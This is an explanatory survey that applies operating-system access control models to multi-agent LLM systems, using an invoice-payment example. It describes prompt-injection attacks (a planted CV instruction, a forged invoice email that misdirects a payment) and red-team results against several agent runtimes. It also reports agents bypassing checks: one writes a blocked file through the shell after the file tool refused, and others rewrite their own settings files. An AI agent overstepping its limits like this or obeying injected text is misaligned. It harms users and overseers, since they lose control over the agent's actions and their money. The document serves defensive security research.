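# Operating system access control models applied to multi-agent LLM systems

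## How computers decide who may do what, and what an agent system is

Access control determines which users and programs may read, change or use which resources. Operating systems have needed it since several people first shared one machine, and their designers developed a few general models for it. AI agents now need it too. An agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading a mailbox or making a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies now run several agents together on one job, and someone has to decide what each agent may access. Four operating system models could be used for this: discretionary, role-based, mandatory and capability-based access control.

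### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

Protection was originally meant to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users, for instance by destroying or copying their data or using up the machine's time. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, pointed out that the same reasons apply to protecting programs from each other. For example, a customer may want to call a program that its seller does not let him read, and a programmer may want a debugger that keeps working when the program being debugged fails.

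The literature calls the active party a subject and whatever it tries to use an object. Objects include files, devices and other programs, since one program may try to start or stop another. A subject acts on the authority of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Most operating systems link the two through a user ID. Lecture notes from Rutgers University explain that a running program carries the ID of the user who started it and acts with that user's authority, though some programs, such as a mail server, have their own ID that belongs to no human. Authentication confirms the user's identity, and authorisation, which is the concern of access control, determines what that user may then do.

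Lampson's access matrix puts these decisions in one table. Each row stands for a subject (he writes "domain", meaning a context in which a program has certain powers) and each column for an object. Each cell holds the subject's rights over the object, such as "read", "write" or "owner". In symbols, subject *d* may perform operation *r* on object *x* exactly when *r* is in the set *A*[*d*, *x*]. In Lampson's example, domain 1 owns file 1 and can read and write it, while domains 2 and 3 can only read it. If domain 2 tries to write to file 1, the program in charge of files looks up the cell, finds no "write" and refuses.

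Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. The owner of an object may add any right over it to any row. A subject that holds a right but doesn't own the object may pass the right on only if it carries a copy flag. A subject with "control" over another may remove rights from the other's row. The copy flag exists to keep untested subordinate programs from giving access away, a concern that also applies when agents start other agents.

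Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it by column or by row instead of as a whole table. A column is stored with its object as an access control list, which names every subject that has rights over the object. A row is stored with its subject as a capability list, which holds one capability for each object the subject may use. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket", which proves that whoever presents it may use the object named on it.

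Both kinds of list can record the same facts, but they rest on different guarantees. An access control list depends on the system knowing reliably who is asking. Lampson illustrates this with a program numbered 6389 that sends another program the numbers 31, 45 and 9. The other program receives 6389, 31, 45, 9, because the system puts the sender's number in front and the sender cannot alter it. Anybody may know that number, but they cannot use it to impersonate program 6389. With capabilities, the receiver need not know who is asking, but the system must make sure that nobody can forge a token. It is also quicker to look up who can access a file from a column, and what a program can access from a row.

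### The reference monitor

An access matrix only records permissions, so some component has to consult it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described that component as a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program may do. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that one of these people might be hostile and able to run his own programs, so it set three requirements for the monitor.

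- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that a hostile user can alter protects nothing.
- The system must invoke it on every access. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial operating system, GCOS III on the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off. If the supervisor is counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many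 to analyse, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned this kind of experience into design principles. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and they warned that a system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check must update that result when permissions change. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also shortens the list of programs to examine after somebody misuses a privilege.

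Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for fail-safe defaults, under which an empty cell means no access. People usually notice a mistake in a system of explicit permissions because it causes a legitimate request to be refused. A mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should be denied, and may go unnoticed for years.

None of this settles who fills in the cells, or by what rule. The four models differ mainly there:

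- Under discretionary access control, which *LLMAC* (2026) defines in the usual way, the owner of a resource decides who may use it and how.
- Under role-based access control, permissions belong to roles, and a subject has the permissions of the roles it holds.
- Under mandatory access control, system-wide rules compare labels on subjects and data, such as secret or public, and owners cannot override the result.
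- Under capability-based access control, a subject may do whatever its tokens permit, and it can pass a narrower token to another subject.

### Agents, tools and sub-agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model by itself only produces text. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a web search, a shell command or a bank transfer. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that executes the tools.

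Pirch and colleagues trace how such a system handles a request to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime first builds the context, which is all the text given to the model: standing instructions, the user's request, relevant memory such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, here the weather service and a place. The runtime parses the response, executes the call, appends the result to the context and sends it all back to the model, which may then output a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a limit.

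The model never accesses the spreadsheet directly, so the runtime is an obvious place to put a check. Rules written in the context are much weaker. Pirch and colleagues note that the security guidance in an agent's configuration files takes effect only if the model follows it, and later text can override it. An instruction never to pay strangers is therefore only advice to the model unless the runtime enforces access control by refusing the call.

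The AI company Anthropic defines a multi-agent system as one in which several such agents work together. Often one of them starts the others as sub-agents. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context and sees none of its parent's conversation. The parent passes it a single text prompt and gets back only its final message. The developer can list the tools that a sub-agent receives, and a tool left off the list is absent from its session. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the example of a code reviewer that cannot alter the files it reviews because its three tools are all for reading and searching. If the developer writes no list, the sub-agent gets every tool available to sub-agents, which is convenient but the opposite of a fail-safe default.

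*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes agent systems in a form close to Lampson's. Each agent consists of a model, a memory and a toolset, which is a subset of the set *T* of all tools, and agents send each other messages. The toolsets form an access matrix with one row per agent and one column per tool.

That matrix is only part of the policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the effects it is authorised to produce. The paper defines authority as everything a principal may access and bring about, and a permission as one specific allowed operation. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions.

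They also explain why the classical principles are harder to apply once a model picks the steps. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the hosted one discloses the records to another party, and permission to read a record may not include permission to disclose it. The least privilege for the job therefore depends on the plan, which the agent may settle only after it starts work. Complete mediation is also harder, because a single action can trigger effects in other tools, other agents and outside services that a check on the original call doesn't cover.

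Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in an agent's input so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) studies the indirect form, in which the text is in content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a web page or a tool result.

The news site The Record describes a simple case of prompt injection, in which a CV contains a hidden instruction to the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that such attacks are possible because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or they can label the data as data, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction. Messages between agents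 can also carry injected text. Anthropic's runtime now scans a sub-agent's final message for passages shaped like instructions before the parent agent reads it, and flags or neutralises some of them without deleting or rewording anything.

Access control can limit how much an agent can do after a prompt injection succeeds, but it does not prevent the injection. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, compares this to ordinary computers, where access control does not by itself stop phishing or buffer overflows (a class of memory error), yet a secure system without it is unimaginable.

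### An invoice, four agents and four tools

Suppose that a user at a small company asks an agent system to pay supplier 17's invoice, at most 500 euros. A coordinator receives the request and divides up the work. A reader finds the invoice in the mailbox, a payer looks up the supplier and makes the payment, and a messenger sends a confirmation. The tools are `read_inbox`, which returns emails; `read_suppliers`, which returns the company's own supplier records, including account numbers; `pay`, which transfers money; and `send_mail`. The access matrix for this task looks like this:

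| Agent | `read_inbox` | `read_suppliers` | `pay` | `send_mail` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | – | – | – | – |
| Reader | call | – | – | – |
| Payer | – | call | call | – |
| Messenger | – | – | – | call |

Four agents and four tools make sixteen pairs, and the task needs four of them. The coordinator's row is empty because that agent only exchanges messages with the other agents. The `pay` column is an access control list that names only the payer, and the payer's row is a capability list with two entries, `read_suppliers` and `pay`. If the developer had given all four agents every tool, twelve of the sixteen permissions would serve no purpose in this task, including the reader agent's permission to pay.

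Even the four remaining entries are too broad. "Call" in the `pay` column doesn't limit the recipient or the amount, although the user named both. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the user's authority may well extend to every supplier and to larger sums, but the grant covers only supplier 17 and 500 euros. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same objection to a capability for an entire email service. A tighter matrix would restrict the `pay` entry to supplier 17 and a maximum of 500 euros.

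An attacker, not supplier 17, wrote the invoice email, which gives a false account number. The reader has to read the mailbox to do its job, so it reads the email and includes the false number in its report, which the coordinator passes to the payer. If the attacker also told the reader to transfer the money, that attempt would fail because the reader has no access to `pay`, but the payer does. If the payer takes the account number from the company's records, the money goes to supplier 17. If it takes the number from the reader's report, the attacker receives up to 500 euros, even though the payer's row of the matrix allows every call it made.

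## Which parts of an agent system correspond to the kernel, programs and users

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has complete control over the machine. Ordinary programs have fewer powers, and to open a file or a network connection they must use a system call, one of a fixed list of requests to the kernel. The hardware keeps programs out of the kernel's memory, so a program cannot alter the kernel or bypass a refusal. To apply this kind of access control to agents, a designer therefore has to decide which part of the agent system is the kernel. Researchers disagree about this, and the choice determines whether the rules still hold when the model goes wrong.

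### The model as kernel, or as an untrusted user

*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compares the language model to the kernel. The model splits a request into steps and picks tools for each one, much as a kernel turns a user's command into system calls and allocates resources to them. The context corresponds to the machine's memory, tools to devices and programming libraries, and agents, such as a trip planner, to applications that run on top of the model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also called language models "the kernel process of a new operating system" in 2023, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) recounts.

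Pirch and colleagues instead treat the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel. An operating system has to stay secure even when its users fall for phishing emails or install malware. They doubt that anyone will make models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future, so they want the runtime to stay secure even if an attacker fully controls the model's output.

| Part of the agent system | Model as kernel (2023) | Model as untrusted user (2026) |
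|---|---|---|
| Language model | Kernel | User |
| Runtime | Not listed | Kernel |
| Context | Memory | Memory |
| Tools | Devices and libraries | System calls |
| Skills | Not listed | Programs |
| Stored files | Files | Storage |

A skill is a written description of how to do some task with the available tools, and it may bring tools of its own.

The two views differ most in which components people must trust. A system's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and it always includes the kernel. If the model is the kernel, a model that has followed an injected instruction also decides what to permit, and no other component can refuse the request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives two further reasons not to trust the model with this role. If a model denies 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker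 can look for the 1% it allows, and nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) builds its trusted computing base from the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. It leaves the model out, so its security argument should hold for any model.

In the invoice system, if the payer's model decides whether a payment is allowed, the attacker's account number is in the same context as the user's instructions, and the attacker may get it to approve the payment. If the runtime decides, it compares the account with the company's record for supplier 17 and the amount with 500 euros, and nothing in the email can change the result.

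*AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system built by several of the researchers behind the 2023 picture, who dropped its central comparison. The kernel is ordinary software that treats each model as a "core", like a processor core. Agents are still applications, and they reach models and tools through system calls. Before one agent reads another's memory or tool logs, an access manager checks the requesting agent's privilege group. It also asks the user to confirm irreversible operations such as deletions. Mei and colleagues tested whether AIOS maintained task success and speed (it ran agents up to 2.1 times faster), but not whether the access manager would stop an attacker.

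In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also compare the model to a processor, but they regard the whole deployed agent as already being an operating system. They looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. Eleven work in essentially the same way, and 65, mostly protections, have no counterpart. They reached most of these verdicts by analysing documentation and design, and tested 25 mechanisms by experiment.

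Whether the model is more like a user or a processor matters little for access control, because ordinary software has to check its output either way. Some products, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, can nevertheless have a model approve or block actions. Li and colleagues sent these two monitors malformed replies, empty replies and dropped connections. In all ten combinations the product blocked the action, which is the safe response to a failure. But both monitors read the text of the proposed action, which the agent under review writes, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a cleverly worded action could win approval.

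### Where the comparison fails

If the runtime is the kernel, it should perform the access checks. In the agents people use, however, the runtime lacks several properties that make a real kernel effective.

An agent's tools lack the process isolation that an operating system provides. The operating system gives each process, or running program, its own memory. If a script runs three programs in a row and the first reads a file that only the administrator may open, the other two receive only what the first passes on to them. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted text into one context, so what one tool returns can influence the arguments of the next call. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also describes installed skills, the user's request and the files the agent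 reads as sharing one context.

A runtime could instead give each tool call a fresh context that holds only the data for that step. Pirch and colleagues consider this feasible, but none of the four agents did it. Multi-agent systems come closer, because each sub-agent usually has its own context. In the invoice system, that keeps most of the attacker's email away from the payer, but the false account number still reaches it in the reader's report, because isolation limits the channels between two programs without checking the data sent over them.

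The channels between agents also lack the unforgeable sender names that Lampson took for granted. When a sub-agent finishes, the runtime passes its report to the parent with a label naming its author. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent write a false label into its own report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, wrapped the report in a format that kept the label from passing as real. In Codex CLI, the false label was indistinguishable from a genuine one. The experiment did not test whether the false label changed what the parent model did.

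Context also differs from computer memory in how reliably instructions can be kept apart from data. Memory holds both, and attackers used to exploit this by writing code into an area meant for data and getting the processor to run it. Operating systems now mark such areas as non-executable, and the processor enforces the mark. Pirch and colleagues regard defences against prompt injection as attempts to do the same for models, but a model that has learned to ignore instructions in retrieved text does so only most of the time. *Systems Security Foundations* compares this to memory protection built on a hardware mark that works only with some probability. A runtime therefore has to attach its own labels to data, because it cannot rely on the model to track where text came from.

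Skills are only loosely comparable to programs. A program's code determines what it does, whereas a skill is advice to a model that picks the tool calls at run time. The same skill can lead to different calls with another model or task, so reading a skill before installing it is a much weaker safeguard than reading a program's code.

Tools differ from system calls too. On a Unix-like machine, nearly every read of stored data goes through a single system call, so there is one place to check it, but agents often have several tools that can read a file. Some runtimes also let a skill register new tools or replace a trusted tool with its own version, and then the runtime no longer controls its list of calls.

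The most serious difference is in privilege. A real kernel runs in a processor mode that programs cannot enter, but in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that checks file access has the same privileges as the code that processes input. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that when agents run on a user's own computer, every stage of the runtime typically has the full permissions of the person who started it, so no internal boundary would contain a fault in one stage.

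The model cannot tamper with the checks by itself, but a shell command it requests may run under the user account that owns the runtime's files, which lets the command rewrite them. Li and colleagues tested this on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Each agent changed its own settings file in all five runs, but the experiment did not establish whether the program then applied the change.

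Code that runs inside the runtime's own process is a more direct threat. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of SmythOS, a runtime whose access checks wrap the objects that connect it to outside services. Any code in the same process that gets hold of the underlying object avoids the check. Niu and colleagues tested attacks through plugins, third-party code that a runtime loads into itself, on three platforms with five models. Malicious plugins succeeded every time, with every model, on the two platforms that load plugins bundled with skills, and never on the third, which doesn't load them. Because the attack doesn't involve the model, a better model cannot prevent it.

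### How four agents held up

Pirch and colleagues tested how much these gaps matter in practice, using four open-source agents that run on the user's own machine. OpenClaw is a widely used assistant with access to its owner's files, accounts and shell. IronClaw reimplements the same idea with security as its main aim. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container.

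The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios, each aimed at one type of protection. The attacker was either a person who could send the agent messages or the author of a skill the agent had installed. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which they restored to a clean state before every test. Monitoring programs in the machine's kernel watched for the target event, such as a write to a protected file, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of up to three trials.

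The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| Type of protection | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface for tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Process isolation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logging | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
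| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw failed all 16 scenarios. IronClaw and Nanobot each failed seven, but fewer scenarios applied to IronClaw. Four did not apply to it, partly because it has fewer features.

Sandboxing gave the best protection. A sandbox lets a program see and use only the files, network addresses and other resources on an explicit list. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default and failed all five sandboxing scenarios. The three agents with a sandbox together failed two of their fifteen, and Pirch and colleagues attribute both failures to minor mistakes.

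Process isolation was the weakest area, with attacks succeeding in 16 of 18 applicable cases. These cases tested whether one user's session, or one skill, could reach another's data. An attacker could get all four agents to disclose another user's data. All four would also send messages to people outside the conversation, although their designers had built them to reply to incoming messages.

An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials, so these numbers show which attacks were possible, not how often they would work. Pirch and colleagues used the recommended default settings wherever they could, reasoning that most users keep them. An expert could configure the agents more strictly. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but they turned it on, as the project advises.

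The main results also come from a single model, the open-weight Qwen 3.5. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks with other models, IronClaw's results barely changed. On OpenClaw, all 16 attacks had worked with Qwen, but only 11 worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro and five with GPT-5.5, so the 16 out of 16 result applies to OpenClaw with a compliant model. Pirch and colleagues did not rework their OpenClaw prompts for the new models, so a determined attacker would probably do better than five. They also note that the refusals were weak. On IronClaw, a simple prompt injection overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal to disclose another user's secret, while GPT-5.5 carried out the same request and only redacted the secret in its reply.

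Niu and colleagues ran a larger test, with 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a hardened variant of OpenClaw). Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw. NemoClaw's extra protection, which runs the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts, lowered the success rate by only 1.8 percentage points. NemoClaw's sandbox did well in the study by Pirch and colleagues, probably because the two studies tested different things. The sandboxing scenarios in Pirch and colleagues' study targeted the agent's own code, its configuration and secrets on the host, most of which a sandbox protects. Many of Niu and colleagues' tasks try to leak credentials from the agent's own workspace through tools that it is supposed to use, all of which happens inside the sandbox.

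The effect of hardening also varied greatly between models. Moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, but hardly changed the rate against Claude Opus 4.6, which started at about 22%, or against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stayed near 50%. The choice of model therefore affects how often attacks succeed, though no model in the study came close to stopping all of them.

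### Blocking a tool and blocking an effect

Many agents lack complete mediation because they check individual tools, and a check on one tool doesn't stop another tool from producing the same effect.

Li and colleagues observed this directly in Gemini CLI. Its file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that bypasses permission checks, but its shell tool has no such restriction. In five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell every time, including four times after the file tool had blocked the write. No attacker was involved, and the model used the shell to complete its task.

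Network access had the same weakness. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal host under all three coding agents. In tests with a real model, Codex CLI's agent did so in all five runs, Gemini CLI's in one, and Claude Code's in none. All three products used the same model, and Claude Code would have allowed the command, so its result reflects what the model happened to try.

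*Beyond Guardrails*, by Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa of the Federal University of Amazonas, compared removing an agent's tools with protecting the resource itself. The researchers ran OpenClaw in a sandbox under three configurations. The agent had to inspect a code repository in which they had planted an instruction to read a marker file and send its contents to a local server. The permissive configuration gave the agent its full set of tools. The restricted one removed selected tools for running processes, writing files and using the web. The hardened one protected the targets by letting only the administrator account read the file and blocking the agent's environment from reaching the server.

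They tested each configuration in two ways. One was direct probes, which attempted the operations in the agent's environment without going through the agent. In the restricted configuration, all three attempts at each operation succeeded: reading the file, contacting the server and starting a new process. This was despite the agent no longer having tools to contact the server or start a process. In the hardened configuration, every attempt to read the file or reach the server failed.

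They also had the agent work on the repository ten times in each configuration. It obtained the marker in six runs with the full set of tools, six with the restricted set and none with the hardened configuration, where it tried eight times. The hardened configuration did not seem to hinder the real task, which the agent completed in eight runs, compared with five in each of the others.

The probes are stronger evidence than the agent's runs. The restricted agent could still read files, so its six successes show only that taking away other tools does not protect a file. The probes reached the server from the restricted environment, but the agent never did in its ten runs, and Silva and colleagues could not determine why. The study is also small, with one 9-billion-parameter model and one planted instruction. The 95% interval is 31% to 83% for six successes in ten, and 0% to about 28% for none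 in ten.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a design for an agent runtime, concludes that checks belong in the code that touches the resource, not in the wrapper the model sees. Zhang adds that a refusal proves only that one action failed, not that its effect is impossible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the checks to be split among several parts of a reference monitor, such as a gateway for tools and a proxy for network traffic, as long as the parts together cover every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them.

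This is harder when some agents run elsewhere. *AgentKernel* notes that OpenFang, a runtime with mandatory checks on the agents it hosts, cannot check the tool calls or memory of outside agents that connect to it.

In the invoice system, the reader has no permission to call `pay`, but this blocks only that one tool. Suppose the developer later gives the reader a shell to open attachments, and the shell runs under the same user account as the runtime. A command could then read the payment service's key from a file and contact the service without calling `pay`. The access matrix would still look correct. To prevent this, the developer has to run the reader in a sandbox that can reach neither the key nor the payment service. This restriction applies to every tool the reader has.

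## Discretionary access control: agents that act with their user's permissions

The shell in the invoice example could read the payment service's key because it ran under the user's account. Ordinary programs usually run this way, and so do many agents. The model behind this arrangement is discretionary access control.

*Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), which set requirements for computers that handle classified information, gives the standard definition of discretionary access control. Access to an object depends on the identity of the subject or of the groups it belongs to. A subject that holds a permission can also pass it on to any other subject, "perhaps indirectly", unless mandatory rules prevent this. Most systems give each object an owner who grants and withdraws access, though the definition doesn't mention owners. Jordan (1987) notes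 in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* that owners may decide based on need to know, or simply on whom they like.

### Permission by identity

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes how early Unix applied discretionary access control. Each file has one owner, who sets separate read, write and execute permissions for the owner and for everyone else. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel compares the program's user ID with the file's owner and applies the matching permissions.

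A program normally passes its user's ID on to any program it starts. If Alice starts an agent, which starts a shell, which starts a script, the kernel treats all three as Alice. If she asks the agent to sort one folder of invoices, it can therefore also read her tax returns and the keys she uses to log in to other machines. Alice never decided to grant this access, because the system has no step for making that decision.

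A program opens a file with a call such as `open("invoice.pdf", O_RDONLY)`, which gives the file's name and the operation, here reading. The name carries no permission, so whether the call succeeds depends on who is running the program. That user's permissions apply automatically to whatever the program names, which security researchers call ambient authority. The program cannot specify which of those permissions it means to use or for whom, as in a well-known case of a compiler that overwrote a billing file because a customer gave it that file's name.

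Ambient authority is riskier in an agent than in an ordinary program, where the programmer or the user normally chooses which files to open. An agent's language model writes the file names after reading text that may come from strangers, so a stranger may influence which of Alice's files the agent opens.

### The Trojan horse

Jordan explains the classic weakness of discretionary access control with two users, Doe and Drake. Doe has a sensitive file, and its access control list lets only him read it. Drake writes a useful utility with a hidden function that copies Doe's file into one of Drake's own files. He sets the permissions on his file so that Doe's programs can write to it and he can read it, then recommends the utility to Doe. When Doe runs it, the utility works as promised but also copies the sensitive file, and the system allows every step because the program is running as Doe.

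Such a program is called a Trojan horse. Doe's access control list was correct, and a more detailed one would not have helped as long as he could read the file himself. Jordan concludes that discretionary controls prevent accidents and keep honest users out of each other's files, but that stopping a determined attacker requires other means, such as mandatory rules. Running each program with least privilege would also limit the damage.

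Agents make this attack easier. Drake had to write a program and persuade Doe to run it. If Doe already runs an agent that reads his email, Drake may only need to send him a message.

Suppose the user in the invoice example runs all four agents under one account, with the user's logins for the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment service. Each service receives the same identity whichever agent is calling, so it cannot accept the payer's calls and refuse the reader's. All sixteen agent-tool pairs are allowed, although the task needs only four. If an email tells the reader to transfer money and the reader's model follows the instruction, the transfer now succeeds, whereas the narrower matrix stopped it. The reader could also look up the supplier records and mail them to the attacker. Nothing limits the payment to supplier 17 or to 500 euros either.

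Discretionary access control also allows the user to create a separate account for each agent and put only the payer on the access control list for `pay`, which would restore the four-entry matrix. But somebody would then have to maintain the accounts and lists, and if the payer may pass on its permission, it could still give `pay` to the reader.

### Whether a permission can spread

If subjects can pass on permissions, a series of legitimate grants might give a right to somebody who should not have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether an algorithm could detect this in advance.

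In their model, a system has a fixed set of rights and a fixed set of commands for changing the access matrix. A command checks that certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it runs a series of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing a file checks that the person issuing it owns the file, then enters "read" in the cell for a friend and that file.

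A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Ordinary sharing also counts as a leak, so the test is useful only if it excludes grants by people the user trusts.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof constructs an access matrix that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model that can carry out any computation. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, rights record the symbols on the tape and the machine's state, and each command performs one step. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every machine whether that will happen, so none can tell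 for every system whether a right will leak. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrects two errors in the original paper, neither of which affects this theorem.

The answer changes when the commands are more restricted:

| Rules for changing the matrix | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands | No |
| Any commands except those that create subjects or objects | Yes, but probably only in exponential time |
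| Commands that each perform a single operation | Yes |
| Graham and Denning's ownership rules (1972) | Yes, in cubic time |

Single-operation commands are too limited for real systems, since no command could both create a file and record its owner. Graham and Denning's rules are more realistic. Li and Tripunitara gave the cubic-time algorithm for these rules in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, where they call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable under discretionary access control. They argue that the 1976 model is much broader and includes systems in which no user controls anything. Sometimes it is obvious whether a system is safe, as when an untrusted subject owns an object and can give anybody access to it.

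An agent that starts a sub-agent creates a new subject and gives it rights, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that sub-agents may delegate further. The theorem therefore rules out a universal checker that decides, from any runtime's delegation rules, whether `pay` can spread. Capping the number of sub-agents would make the question decidable, but not necessarily easy.

Despite the theorem, a designer can still choose rules that are simple to analyse. Suppose a sub-agent can receive only permissions its parent holds, and no agent can gain permissions any other way. Then, if only the payer starts with `pay`, only the payer and its descendants can ever hold it, however many sub-agents the reader starts. If every new sub-agent instead receives all the tools, any agent that can start one can make payments through it.

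Even under the stricter rule, the payer could have many descendants. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that repairs a live service by starting sub-agents, which start their own specialists. Each descendant with authority to act adds another way for prompt injection or a tool failure to cause irreversible harm.

Safety in the 1976 sense also concerns only rights, and information can escape without any right leaking. Drake read a copy of Doe's file without ever gaining permission to read the original.

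Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict for every agent and input whether the agent will run a dangerous program. Their proof uses an agent that runs the dangerous program only after some other program finishes. Predicting what this agent will do requires deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. Limiting memory and running time makes prediction possible but still intractable. A runtime can check each payment when an agent requests it without predicting the agent's behaviour.

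### The case for inherited permissions

Inherited permissions are simple and familiar, and nobody has to write a new policy. A company's existing access control lists continue to work, so an employee who cannot open the payroll records cannot open them through an agent running under the same account. Users still decide who can access their files, and the agent can take on an unexpected task without waiting for an administrator to grant it permissions.

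A narrower policy is also hard to write when the agent chooses its own steps. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, says in Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful.

The user controls only which other people and accounts get access. The operating system cannot distinguish actions the user wanted from actions the agent chose, because both come from the same account. Inherited permissions do limit an agent to what its user could do, but for a finance manager that may include paying any supplier. Nandakumara adds that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

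Asking the user to approve each action restores some control, but only if the user reads the requests and has not saved a blanket approval. Inheriting the user's permissions is therefore easiest to defend for an agent that works only on trusted material and can do little damage. The invoice system is a poor candidate because it reads email from strangers and can move money.

### How current agents run

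Claude Code's documentation describes a coding agent that has many controls but still runs with its user's permissions. In manual mode, it starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, which is now the starting mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, a separate model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The agent runs under its user's account in both modes, and Anthropic warns that a shell command approved in manual mode "can still write anywhere your user account can".

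To restrict Claude Code's shell commands through the operating system, the user has to turn on a sandbox. Anthropic explains that this sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, which follow Claude Code's own permission rules. Local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) keep the user's full access. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts these parts too. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in isolated virtual machines. Each session gets a short-lived credential, and the user's GitHub credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

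Claude Code also has a non-discretionary control. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for its users, an organisation can deny access to certain paths, and individual users cannot override that rule. They can, however, widen what sandboxed commands may read.

The personal assistant OpenClaw is a plainer case of inherited access, since it has no sandbox by default.

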